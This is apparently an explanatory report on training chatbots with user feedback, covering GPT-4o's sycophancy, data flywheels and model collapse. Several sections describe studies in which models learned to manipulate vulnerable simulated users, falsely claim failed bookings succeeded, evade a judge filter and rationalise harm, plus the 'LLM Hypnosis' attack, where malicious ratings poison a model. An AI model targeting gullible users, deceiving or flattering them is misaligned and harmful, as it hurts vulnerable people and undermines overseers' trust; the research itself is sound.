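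The tests before launch mostly looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI tried several candidate versions on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Staff set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

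OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to choose between favourable numbers and the concerns of a few experts, and it launched the model because users in the trial had liked it. It has since said this was the wrong decision and says it will let such concerns block a release.

The A/B test could not have shown whether the model's answers had improved, because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which are all forms of acceptance. If training has made a model better at winning approval, it will score higher on such a test even if its answers are no better. OpenAI's offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but they were too limited to catch sycophancy, and the warning came from the tone team instead.

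Complaints began almost immediately after launch. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. Users caught this failure quickly because extravagant praise, unlike slight overconfidence, is easy to notice and share.

The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy is less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's fuller account gave an "early assessment" that several changes may each have contributed when combined. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much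 weight on exchanges users liked. None of these accounts reports how heavily each training signal was weighted or compares the model with one trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG, the version OpenAI went back to. OpenAI had released GG in March, before it added the new thumbs signal, so that signal cannot be the whole explanation. Other user feedback could still have contributed, since OpenAI says it uses ratings more generally to shape its models. Meta's experiment is better evidence that giving approval more weight changes a model's behaviour, because its three versions differed only in that weight. The GPT-4o episode mainly shows that a large company's normal tests can miss such a change.

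### When approval does track quality

Developers who train on user feedback can reply that people usually prefer good answers to bad ones, and much of the evidence supports this. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions generally correlated positively with helpfulness, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the repeat of the 2024 experiment, training on ordinary chatbot preferences greatly improved accuracy when the model could read the story.

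The acceptance formula supports this reply if users accept right answers more often than wrong ones and the versions being compared have the same $a_R$ and $a_W$. The version with higher acceptance must then also be more accurate. Acceptance misleads when versions differ in how convincing their errors are. That is less likely when a developer chooses among a few models not trained on acceptance, and more likely after thousands of training steps that reward any persuasive habit. Acceptance can therefore work well for comparing models but stop working once models are trained to increase it.

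Users' approval is also more informative when they discover mistakes quickly. A programmer who runs the suggested code and sees it crash will probably reject it. If such rejections bring $a_W$ down to 10% while $a_R$ stays at 90%, each additional correct answer in a hundred adds 0.8 acceptances, over three times as many as in the polished style above. Jones and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told people the right answer after each conversation. They point out that feedback this quick and clear may be uncommon, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the results of financial or career advice can take years to appear.

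For some requests, the user's approval is close to the real goal. A warmer birthday message, for example, has mostly succeeded if the user who asked for it likes it. In the fact-check of 50 conversations, most exchanges were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. But even in these exchanges, a user can like an answer that is factually wrong, such as a recommendation for a book that doesn't exist.

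Most products use one model for all of these requests, and training can teach it to treat them differently. In the worked example, the assistant with the highest acceptance rate would give plain answers where users check every answer and polished ones where they check less. A developer who measured accuracy only on questions with quick, visible outcomes, such as whether code runs, would see no decline.

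## Users who can be misled and users who attack the loop

A model can adapt to the user as well as to the question. A chatbot may see a user's earlier messages, a profile or a stored memory of past chats, any of which can indicate which replies that user tends to like. Training on approval then favours giving each group of users the replies it likes, even if this harms some users.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users want encouragement to keep gambling, and the rest want honest advice.

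| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

The last policy gets the most approval. An A/B test would show a gain of 1.2 points, and someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no harmful ones.

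The model must be able to recognise the small group, though. If the available cues give a probability $g$ that a user belongs to it, encouragement pays when

$$0.9g + 0.1(1-g) > 0.3g + 0.8(1-g), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad g > \tfrac{7}{13} \approx 54\%$$

Since the group is only 2% of users, a cue would have to be about 57 times as common inside it as outside to push $g$ that high. The group's rarity therefore gives it some protection when the cues are weak, but a stored note that someone always follows the chatbot's advice could be a strong enough cue.

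### Training on simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such a policy unprompted. They built four settings and used a language model to write about 128,000 opening situations for them.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
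|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking through a tool that always failed | Good news, since they couldn't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | Advice that led them to try it, because it then went well | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
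| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

All the feedback came from a language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. Language models were bad at imitating people who rate only occasionally, so the researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest.

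The chatbot was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. The researchers trained it with KTO, a method that makes liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable, relative to a reference model. KTO suits product logs because it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until simulated satisfaction stopped rising. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

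In those runs every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The researchers then tested the therapy setting with a mix of gameable users and users who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

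Williams and colleagues worried that the word "gullible" was too obvious a cue, so they tried others, with gameable users making up half of the total. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to target gameable users even faster, perhaps because "gullible" had made it more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages and differed only in what they said later, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Cues that weak might not be enough for the model to learn to target gameable users if they made up only 2% of the total.

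### What safety training and filtering changed

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety data into each round of training. This barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, though, so the model looked safer than it was. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on these tests as the original, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

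The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. The researchers tried having it judge by a general question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. The judge missed this subtler tactic, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy chats and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. Filtering did not change what the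 users rewarded, so training still favoured responses that they approved of and the judge failed to flag.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What later work confirms

The experiment put unusually strong pressure on the model. The booking tool never worked, risky choices turned out well, and the researchers evaluated the version with the highest simulated satisfaction. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Simulated users also have quirks that people lack. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to exploit a simulated user's predictable phrasing, which raised their training reward without improving their general ability. Some of the harm in Williams and colleagues' settings may likewise have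 come from oddities in how Llama rates replies.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the paper measured how much more harmful the replies to those users became. Targeting appeared again, but it depended on the setting. Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy chats (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting) but more in risky advice and politics (0.81 and 0.72).

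The researchers then changed the risky-advice setting step by step to find out why. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger models seem better at responding to an explicit reason for caution, but also better at detecting when someone is seeking approval and exploiting it.

Safety training made models less harmful in therapy chats. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no targeting. But good behaviour early in training did not guarantee good behaviour later. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no targeting for the first half of its training, then ended up worse than two smaller models.

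The training method may also explain why 2% of users had so much influence in the original experiment. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, as Meta did, so the model could learn a harmful strategy only if it appeared among the few replies the model generated for a prompt. Williams and colleagues picked the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations. On average, about three of the 160 would involve gameable users. If all three were among the 10 best, 2% of users would supply 30% of the positive examples. A developer who trains only on rare, enthusiastic reactions selects examples in a similar way.

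Evidence from a real product supports the premise that some people approve of replies that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's views or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements and the conversation showed signs of harm, often including regret, apparently because these users recognised the harm.

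Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common severe risk was to the user's beliefs, and it occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so nobody knows whether the same people would have liked a more careful reply just as much.

But a company doesn't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting the reply it scored highest, from as many as 32, didn't change the rate of risky replies much, so the reward model didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies or correct for it.

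Reports about ChatGPT suggest that it harms some users far more than others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe emails OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement.

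These are allegations and individual cases, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cautions that they don't establish that the chatbot caused each death. They also could have happened without the model singling out vulnerable users, because a model that agrees with everyone does far more damage to someone who believes that their family is spying on them than to someone choosing a sofa. None of this evidence shows that a deployed model has learned from ratings to treat vulnerable users differently.

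### What happened to Tay

Some users deliberately push a model towards harm. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for breaking their safety rules, though these users may only have wanted more such responses. A hostile user may instead want to change what the model tells other people.

Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of users attacking the loop. The chatbot, which had the persona of a young American woman, joined Twitter in March 2016 and was posting racist messages within hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

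The public evidence doesn't establish that users retrained Tay within a day, though people often describe it that way. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it both parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Parroting requires no learning, but two other reports suggest that Tay did more than parrot. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay went on to generate offensive posts of its own. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* quotes a claim on Tay's website that it got smarter the more people chatted with it.

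But the website also said this would make the experience more personal, which could mean that Tay stored notes about each user. Tay could also have produced offensive posts by drawing on recent messages, without any change to its weights. The case shows how quickly a public chatbot can attract abuse, but it is weak evidence about how hostile feedback affects training.

### False ratings that change answers for everyone

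Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated an attacker with an ordinary account who could only send prompts and rate the replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter open model on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary feedback, then tested how it answered other people's questions.

When 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Each question had two options, so 51% is about what random guessing would produce. For false financial news, the share rose higher, from 34% to about 81%.

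When the model answered in its own words, it did not repeat the false facts at that volume of ratings. They appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code was much easier to promote, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with just 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model favour something it already does than contradict what it has learned.

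The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This is probably because the malicious ratings all push in the same direction, while most of the others concern unrelated topics. If only five of the ordinary ratings concern the same question, the attacker supplies 1% of all ratings but 95% of those on that question. Adding users therefore doesn't protect a topic that few of them ask about. The model's general test scores hardly changed, so a broad benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

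Hillel and colleagues did not attack a real product, and in their experiment all the malicious ratings reached training. Meta's practice of thinning out near-duplicate conversations might have removed many of them. The effect also seems to depend on the training method. Hillel and colleagues call their results with DPO comparable, but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers.

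### Which loops are most exposed, and what protection costs

Rare signals are easier to distort. If users add a heart to 0.1% of replies, as on Meta AI, a million replies produce about 1,000 hearts. Fifty hostile accounts giving 20 hearts each would add another 1,000, or half of the new total. In contrast, 1,000 false acceptances would amount to one for every 400,000 requests that Cursor's Tab handles in a day. A developer who gives the rare signal a large weight in training further increases the attackers' influence.

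Frequent updates let attackers find out sooner whether their ratings have worked, and give engineers less time to notice an unusual burst of feedback. A developer with a fast loop can also replace a damaged checkpoint quickly, but only after someone notices the damage.

Memory and user profiles raise the risk of targeting because they help the model distinguish between users. Training on paid annotators' feedback carries less of this risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

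The obvious defence against false ratings is to limit how many count from each account. Suppose 1,000 frequent users each give 20 ratings and 10,000 occasional users each give one. Counting at most two per account would reduce an attacker's 200 ratings to two, but it would also reduce the honest ratings from 30,000 to 12,000. If all ratings were independent, the random error in an average would grow by a factor of √(30/12), or about 1.6. The actual increase would be smaller, because one person's 20 ratings partly reflect the same tastes.

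In this example, the limit also cuts frequent users' share of the ratings from two thirds to one sixth. This makes the data more representative of all users but gives less influence to those who know the product best.

An attacker with 100 accounts could still get 200 ratings through, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. Requiring payment or proof of identity would help, but it would drive away some people who want to ask about health or legal problems anonymously. The developer must also apply the limit before it separates conversations from user IDs to protect privacy.

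Discarding ratings that disagree with the majority would stop a lone attacker, but it would also remove the rating of the one pharmacist who notices a wrong dose. Screening feedback with a judge model can also remove useful feedback, because judges can miss what a complaint contributes, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

A limit on ratings per account would not protect the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, who rated honestly and no more often than anyone else. Discarding minority opinions might remove their ratings, but it would also remove those of any small group with unusual needs.

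## What repeated rounds of retraining do

In a data flywheel, better models attract more use, and more use produces better models. Whether the gains compound, as the name implies, depends on how much each turn adds. Suppose that doubling a product's data always raises its use by 10%. A developer who starts logging twice as much from each user gets 10% more use, which brings 10% more data, which raises use by another 1.3%. The next turn adds 0.2%. Use ends up about 12% higher, with less than two percentage points of that coming from the loop. Each turn adds less than the one before unless doubling the data at least doubles use.

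*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users, where a company pools many customers' data, from learning within a user, where a product improves for one person as that person uses it. Cursor's Tab learns across users. A thermostat that adapts to one household and a chatbot that remembers someone's tastes both learn within a user. Learning within a user gives people a reason to stay, because a rival product would have to learn their habits from scratch. Learning across users gives a company an advantage only while more data makes the product noticeably better.

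That effect usually weakens. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, adding 300 ratings to 100 halves the error, but adding 300 to 10,000 reduces it by only 1.5%. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) gives speech recognition as an extreme case, where better AI and public datasets have removed most of the value of a company's own customer data. Ordinary network effects, such as those of a messaging service, weaken less with growth because each new member is still someone the others can write to.

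### What search engines show

Some of the best evidence on the value of more user data comes from web search. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it. People who didn't know which search engine produced the results then rated a sample of them.

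For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, Cliqz did clearly worse than Google, and its quality was still rising when it used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so most searches were the kind that more data still improved. However, a query counted as rare if Cliqz's users seldom typed it, and some of those queries may be common at Google. The experiment also can't establish whether Cliqz would have caught up with enough data.

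*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) raised the possibility that data matters mostly at a scale any serious newcomer could reach. Klein and colleagues' results fit that idea for popular queries but not for rare ones. Klein and colleagues also summarise two related studies. Schaefer and Sapi found in Yahoo's logs that results improved faster with more searches when Yahoo knew more about the people searching, so data on individuals can make pooled data more useful. Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a Chinese search engine that stopped using the market leader's data in results for some randomly chosen users. Those users' click rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

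Klein and colleagues note that a US federal judge has ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, especially through exclusive deals that made it the default on other companies' devices. These deals bring in users, who generate data, so Google's market share alone can't show how much the data contributed. The Cliqz experiment is more informative because it varied only the amount of data.

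AI products probably have a similar split between common and rare requests. Another million accepted suggestions in Python may barely improve a coding assistant, while a few thousand in an obscure language could help a lot. Language models also apply what they learn from one request to others, which should reduce how much data they need on each kind of request.

More data reduces random error, but it can't correct a signal that is wrong in the same direction every time. In the earlier example, dissatisfied users rated more often, so measured satisfaction was 37% when true satisfaction was 70%. Increasing the number of ratings from 950 to 95,000 would reduce the standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16, but the estimate would still be 33 points too low. Similarly, a larger log of acceptances shows more precisely what users accept, whether or not what they accept is correct.

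### Nineteen rounds of retraining on accepted answers

Repeated retraining can turn a small bias into a large one. In the earlier example of two styles, users accepted 78% of plain answers and 87.5% of polished ones, although the polished ones were less accurate. Suppose a model starts with 10% polished answers. After each round, the developer retrains it to reproduce the answers that users accepted, in the same proportions. If $s_t$ is the polished share in round $t$, then

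$$s_{t+1} = \frac{0.875\,s_t}{0.875\,s_t + 0.78\,(1-s_t)}, \qquad \frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = 1.12 \times \frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The odds of a polished answer grow by 12% a round.

| Rounds | Polished share | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 26% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 9.9 |
| 19 | 50% | 82.7% | 75.0% | 13.4 |
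| 38 | 90% | 86.5% | 71.0% | 19.5 |

Polished answers would reach half of the total in about four days if each round took five hours, as it does for Cursor's Composer, or in about a year and a half if rounds were monthly.

No single round would look alarming, because acceptance rises every time and accuracy never falls by more than 0.3 points. If the developer compared each version only with the previous one, it would have to check about 180,000 answers from each for even the largest drop to be twice its standard error. Checking about 900 answers each from the first and nineteenth versions would be enough to detect the four-point difference between them.

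Real training differs from this example in ways that can speed up the drift or stop it. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in steps whose size the developer chooses, rather than copying accepted answers in proportion, so the same shift might take three rounds or three hundred. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model limits the drift. With $\beta = 0.1$ and acceptance as the reward, the formula in Lambert's lecture gives a final share of 22% for polished answers. But if the developer resets the reference to the latest model after every round, as some recipes roughly do, each round can move the model equally far again, and polished answers exceed half of the total in the third round.

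Developers also change their rewards and replace the base model. Starting from a new base model removes the drift from the weights, though training that model on old logs can bring the drift back. If users accept the more accurate style more often, the model improves every round by the same arithmetic.

### Retraining on what people pick

Users of image generators make this kind of selection. Midjourney typically makes four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of such enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when developers repeat this selection and training many times.

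They assume that each output $x$ has a fixed reward $r(x)$, which represents how much people like it, and that a person choosing among $K$ outputs picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $K$ is very large and the model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

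This has the same form as the optimum for reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of imitating what people picked therefore have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, and a hundred rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.01$. A developer can end up optimising strongly for people's preferences without ever training a reward model.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average reward rises each round by at least an amount that depends on the variety of the outputs:

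$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] - \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model could reach. The gain comes from differences between outputs, and selection removes those differences. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain and the gains stop. This is a second reason a flywheel may not compound. In the two-style example, acceptance cannot exceed 87.5% unless the model finds a third style, which requires exploration or data from elsewhere.

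The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the simulated choosers preferred aeroplanes, the model ended up drawing almost nothing else. In another test, the choosers preferred any picture that a classifier could identify confidently. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix became more uneven as retraining went on, even though nobody had chosen a favourite class. A preference for clear, confident answers from a chatbot might similarly push out topics on which good answers are rarely clear.

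Mixing in original data limited the effect. When only a third of the training pictures were chosen outputs and the rest were real, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The two-style example behaves in the same way if a fixed share of each round's training data has the original 10% of polished answers:

| Original data in each round | Final share of polished answers |
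|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 61% |
| None | 100% |

Even a small amount of original data keeps polished answers from replacing all others, but 5% is too little to keep them from becoming the majority. The same mixture would also have limited improvement just as much if the polished style had been the better one.

The kind of original data matters too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep four of the ten picture classes at 8% or more of the output each. All four fell short when half of the training data was real pictures spread evenly across the classes. When only a third was real but weighted towards the classes at risk, all four stayed above 8% after 20 rounds. A developer worried about rare requests could keep extra examples of them.

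Real data gives less protection against hostile users. In similar experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not stop people from steering the model by deliberately making bad choices.

### When a model labels its own training data

A model can also amplify a bias without anyone choosing between its outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in a hospital, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. A model that always gives its best guess labels every woman a nurse. If people post those labels online and the developer collects them for the next round of training, the new data contains too many nurses. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses mislabels some individuals but leaves the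 overall proportion unchanged.

Taori and Hashimoto assume that each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and that the developer retrains on everything collected so far. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's outputs are never more biased than its training data by more than a small amount $\delta$. The bias of the model's outputs, compared with the original human labels, then stays below

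$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The formula comes from finding the point where the bias stops growing. Suppose the training data has a bias of $b$ at that point. The model's labels then have a bias of at most $b+\delta$ and make up $k/(m+k)$ of the new data, while the human labels have no bias. Setting $b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$ gives $b = \frac{k}{m}\delta$, and adding the model's own $\delta$ gives the bound. If the model supplies half of the new labels, the bias can reach at most twice its initial size. If it supplies 80%, the bias can reach at most five times its initial size.

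The experiments show how much $\delta$ matters. In the last two rows, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences by either sampling from likely words or searching for the most probable text.

| Bias measured | New data labelled by the model | Rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "dog", in data that is half dogs | 80% | 90 | Up 0.8 points |
| The same | 50% | 90 | Up 0.3 points |
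| People labelled female, in activities where 70% are women | 80% | 16 | 90% to 97% |
| The same | 50% | 16 | 90% to 95% |
| Quotation marks per text, sampling | 80% | 13 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, most probable text | 80% | 13 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The dog classifier started out well calibrated and barely drifted. Its overall accuracy improved by about two points as the dataset grew, so accuracy and bias can rise together. The model that labelled people's sex started 20 points too high, and the bound, at five times that, was more than the scale allows, so it set no real limit. The search for the most probable text exceeded its bound, which suggests that it did not meet the calibration condition.

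This is another reason for a product to vary its outputs. If a system always shows its single most probable answer, its log will exaggerate the model's existing tendencies. Sampling avoids much of that, but it doesn't remove the effect of users' choices. The bound assumes that all of the model's labels enter the next training set. If users keep some kinds of output more often than others, the accepted data is biased even when the model's outputs are perfectly calibrated.

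### When retraining settles

A model can influence its data even when its outputs aren't recorded. *Performative prediction* is the general term for predictions that change what they predict. For example, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked what happens if a developer keeps retraining such a model on the data it has caused. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ is the training loss, each round computes

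$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Repeated retraining provably settles on a single model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data reacts to a change in the model, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its best point. The number $\beta$, unrelated to the penalty strength above, is an upper limit on how quickly the loss's gradient can change. So retraining settles if people react mildly to changes in the model and the training problem has one clear solution.

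If people react strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least one half, and 1 when it predicts less. Each new model is trained on the outcomes that followed the last model's predictions, but its own predictions reverse those outcomes, so the predictions alternate forever. The navigation app would do the same if all drivers followed it and the developer retrained it every night on that day's traffic.

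A model can stop changing under retraining without being a good model. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The new data then matches the prediction, so retraining doesn't correct it. Similarly, if a coding assistant rarely offers long suggestions and its users come to rely on it only for short ones, it will look from the log as if people want short suggestions.

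Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about loops in which the model has a strong influence. He assumes that the outcome for each item is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, $s$, and a part proportional to the model's last prediction $f_t$. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the model's influence and $\delta$ is now a penalty that the developer places on large predictions.

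Suppose two videos would hold viewers for 2 minutes and 1 minute on their own merits. The platform promotes videos with higher predictions more, so each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. If the first model wrongly predicts 0 minutes for the better video and 10 for the worse one, the better video still overtakes in the third round, and the predictions settle at 4 and 2. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes instead, both predictions would grow without limit and the worse video would stay ahead. Adding a penalty of $\delta = 1$ in this second case lets the better video overtake in the fifth round, and the predictions settle at 2.5 and 1.25. Both pairs of settled predictions are too high, but they rank the videos correctly.

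This depends on the model having the same influence on both videos. If promotion added 0.5 minutes per predicted minute for the better video but 0.8 minutes for the worse one, then without a penalty the predictions would settle at 4 minutes for the better video and 5 for the worse one, so the worse video would rank higher. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the settled predictions may then no longer be proportional to the stable part.

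What the stable part consists of matters more for a flywheel. Hardt gives an item's intrinsic quality as an example, but mathematically it is anything in the outcome that the model didn't cause. If people enjoy flattery whatever model they have used before, their enjoyment is a stable signal, and retraining will pick it up as reliably as it picks up quality. The theory gives some reassurance that a loop won't simply amplify its own accidents, but none about the difference between what people like and what is true.

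Even the stable part may differ between a product's current users and the people it hopes to attract. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A flywheel faces this problem because it learns mostly from people who kept using the product.

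### How this differs from model collapse

In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' outputs gradually lose the ability to produce less common content. This can happen even if no one favors some outputs over others. Suppose a model gives a certain unusual answer once in every 1,000 replies on average, and the developer trains the next version on 1,000 of those replies. There is a 37% chance that the answer doesn't appear among them. If it doesn't, and the new model can only reproduce answers from its training data, the answer is permanently lost.

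This loss would not occur with unlimited data, because a model trained perfectly on an infinite supply of its own output would not change, as Hardt shows. If a share $1-\lambda$ of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the source of the fresh data is multiplied by $\lambda$ each round. With 10% fresh data, the gap halves in about seven rounds. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the fresh share falls over time, as long as the sum of the fresh shares across rounds grows without limit.

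Keeping all the old data makes correction much slower. If a tenth of each round's additions are fresh and the developer never discards anything, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds. Halving the gap then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Accumulated data also preserves rare examples, but this calculation leaves out that advantage because it assumes unlimited samples.

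Fresh human writing therefore helps remedy model collapse, but human feedback doesn't necessarily fix the drift in the two-style example, because people's acceptances caused that drift. Data that doesn't depend on whether a user liked the model's answer would help, such as text written by someone who never saw that answer or the result of an independent check.

Both problems can occur in the same product. Retraining on accepted outputs reduces variety by selection, and training on a limited number of them reduces it further by chance. The emojis in Meta's social chat models, which may have passed from one version to the next through the logs, were close to a third case.

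### Users change too

The two-style example assumes that users always accept the same share of each style. But using a model may change what people want, how they write and how carefully they check its output.

Wei and colleagues cite several studies of how AI models change what people write and think. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that writing with a language model alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's texts. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI assistance made people's stories more alike. Another study found that writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's own opinions on the subject. If these findings hold, the fresh human data that protects against model collapse becomes less independent of the models as more people write with them.

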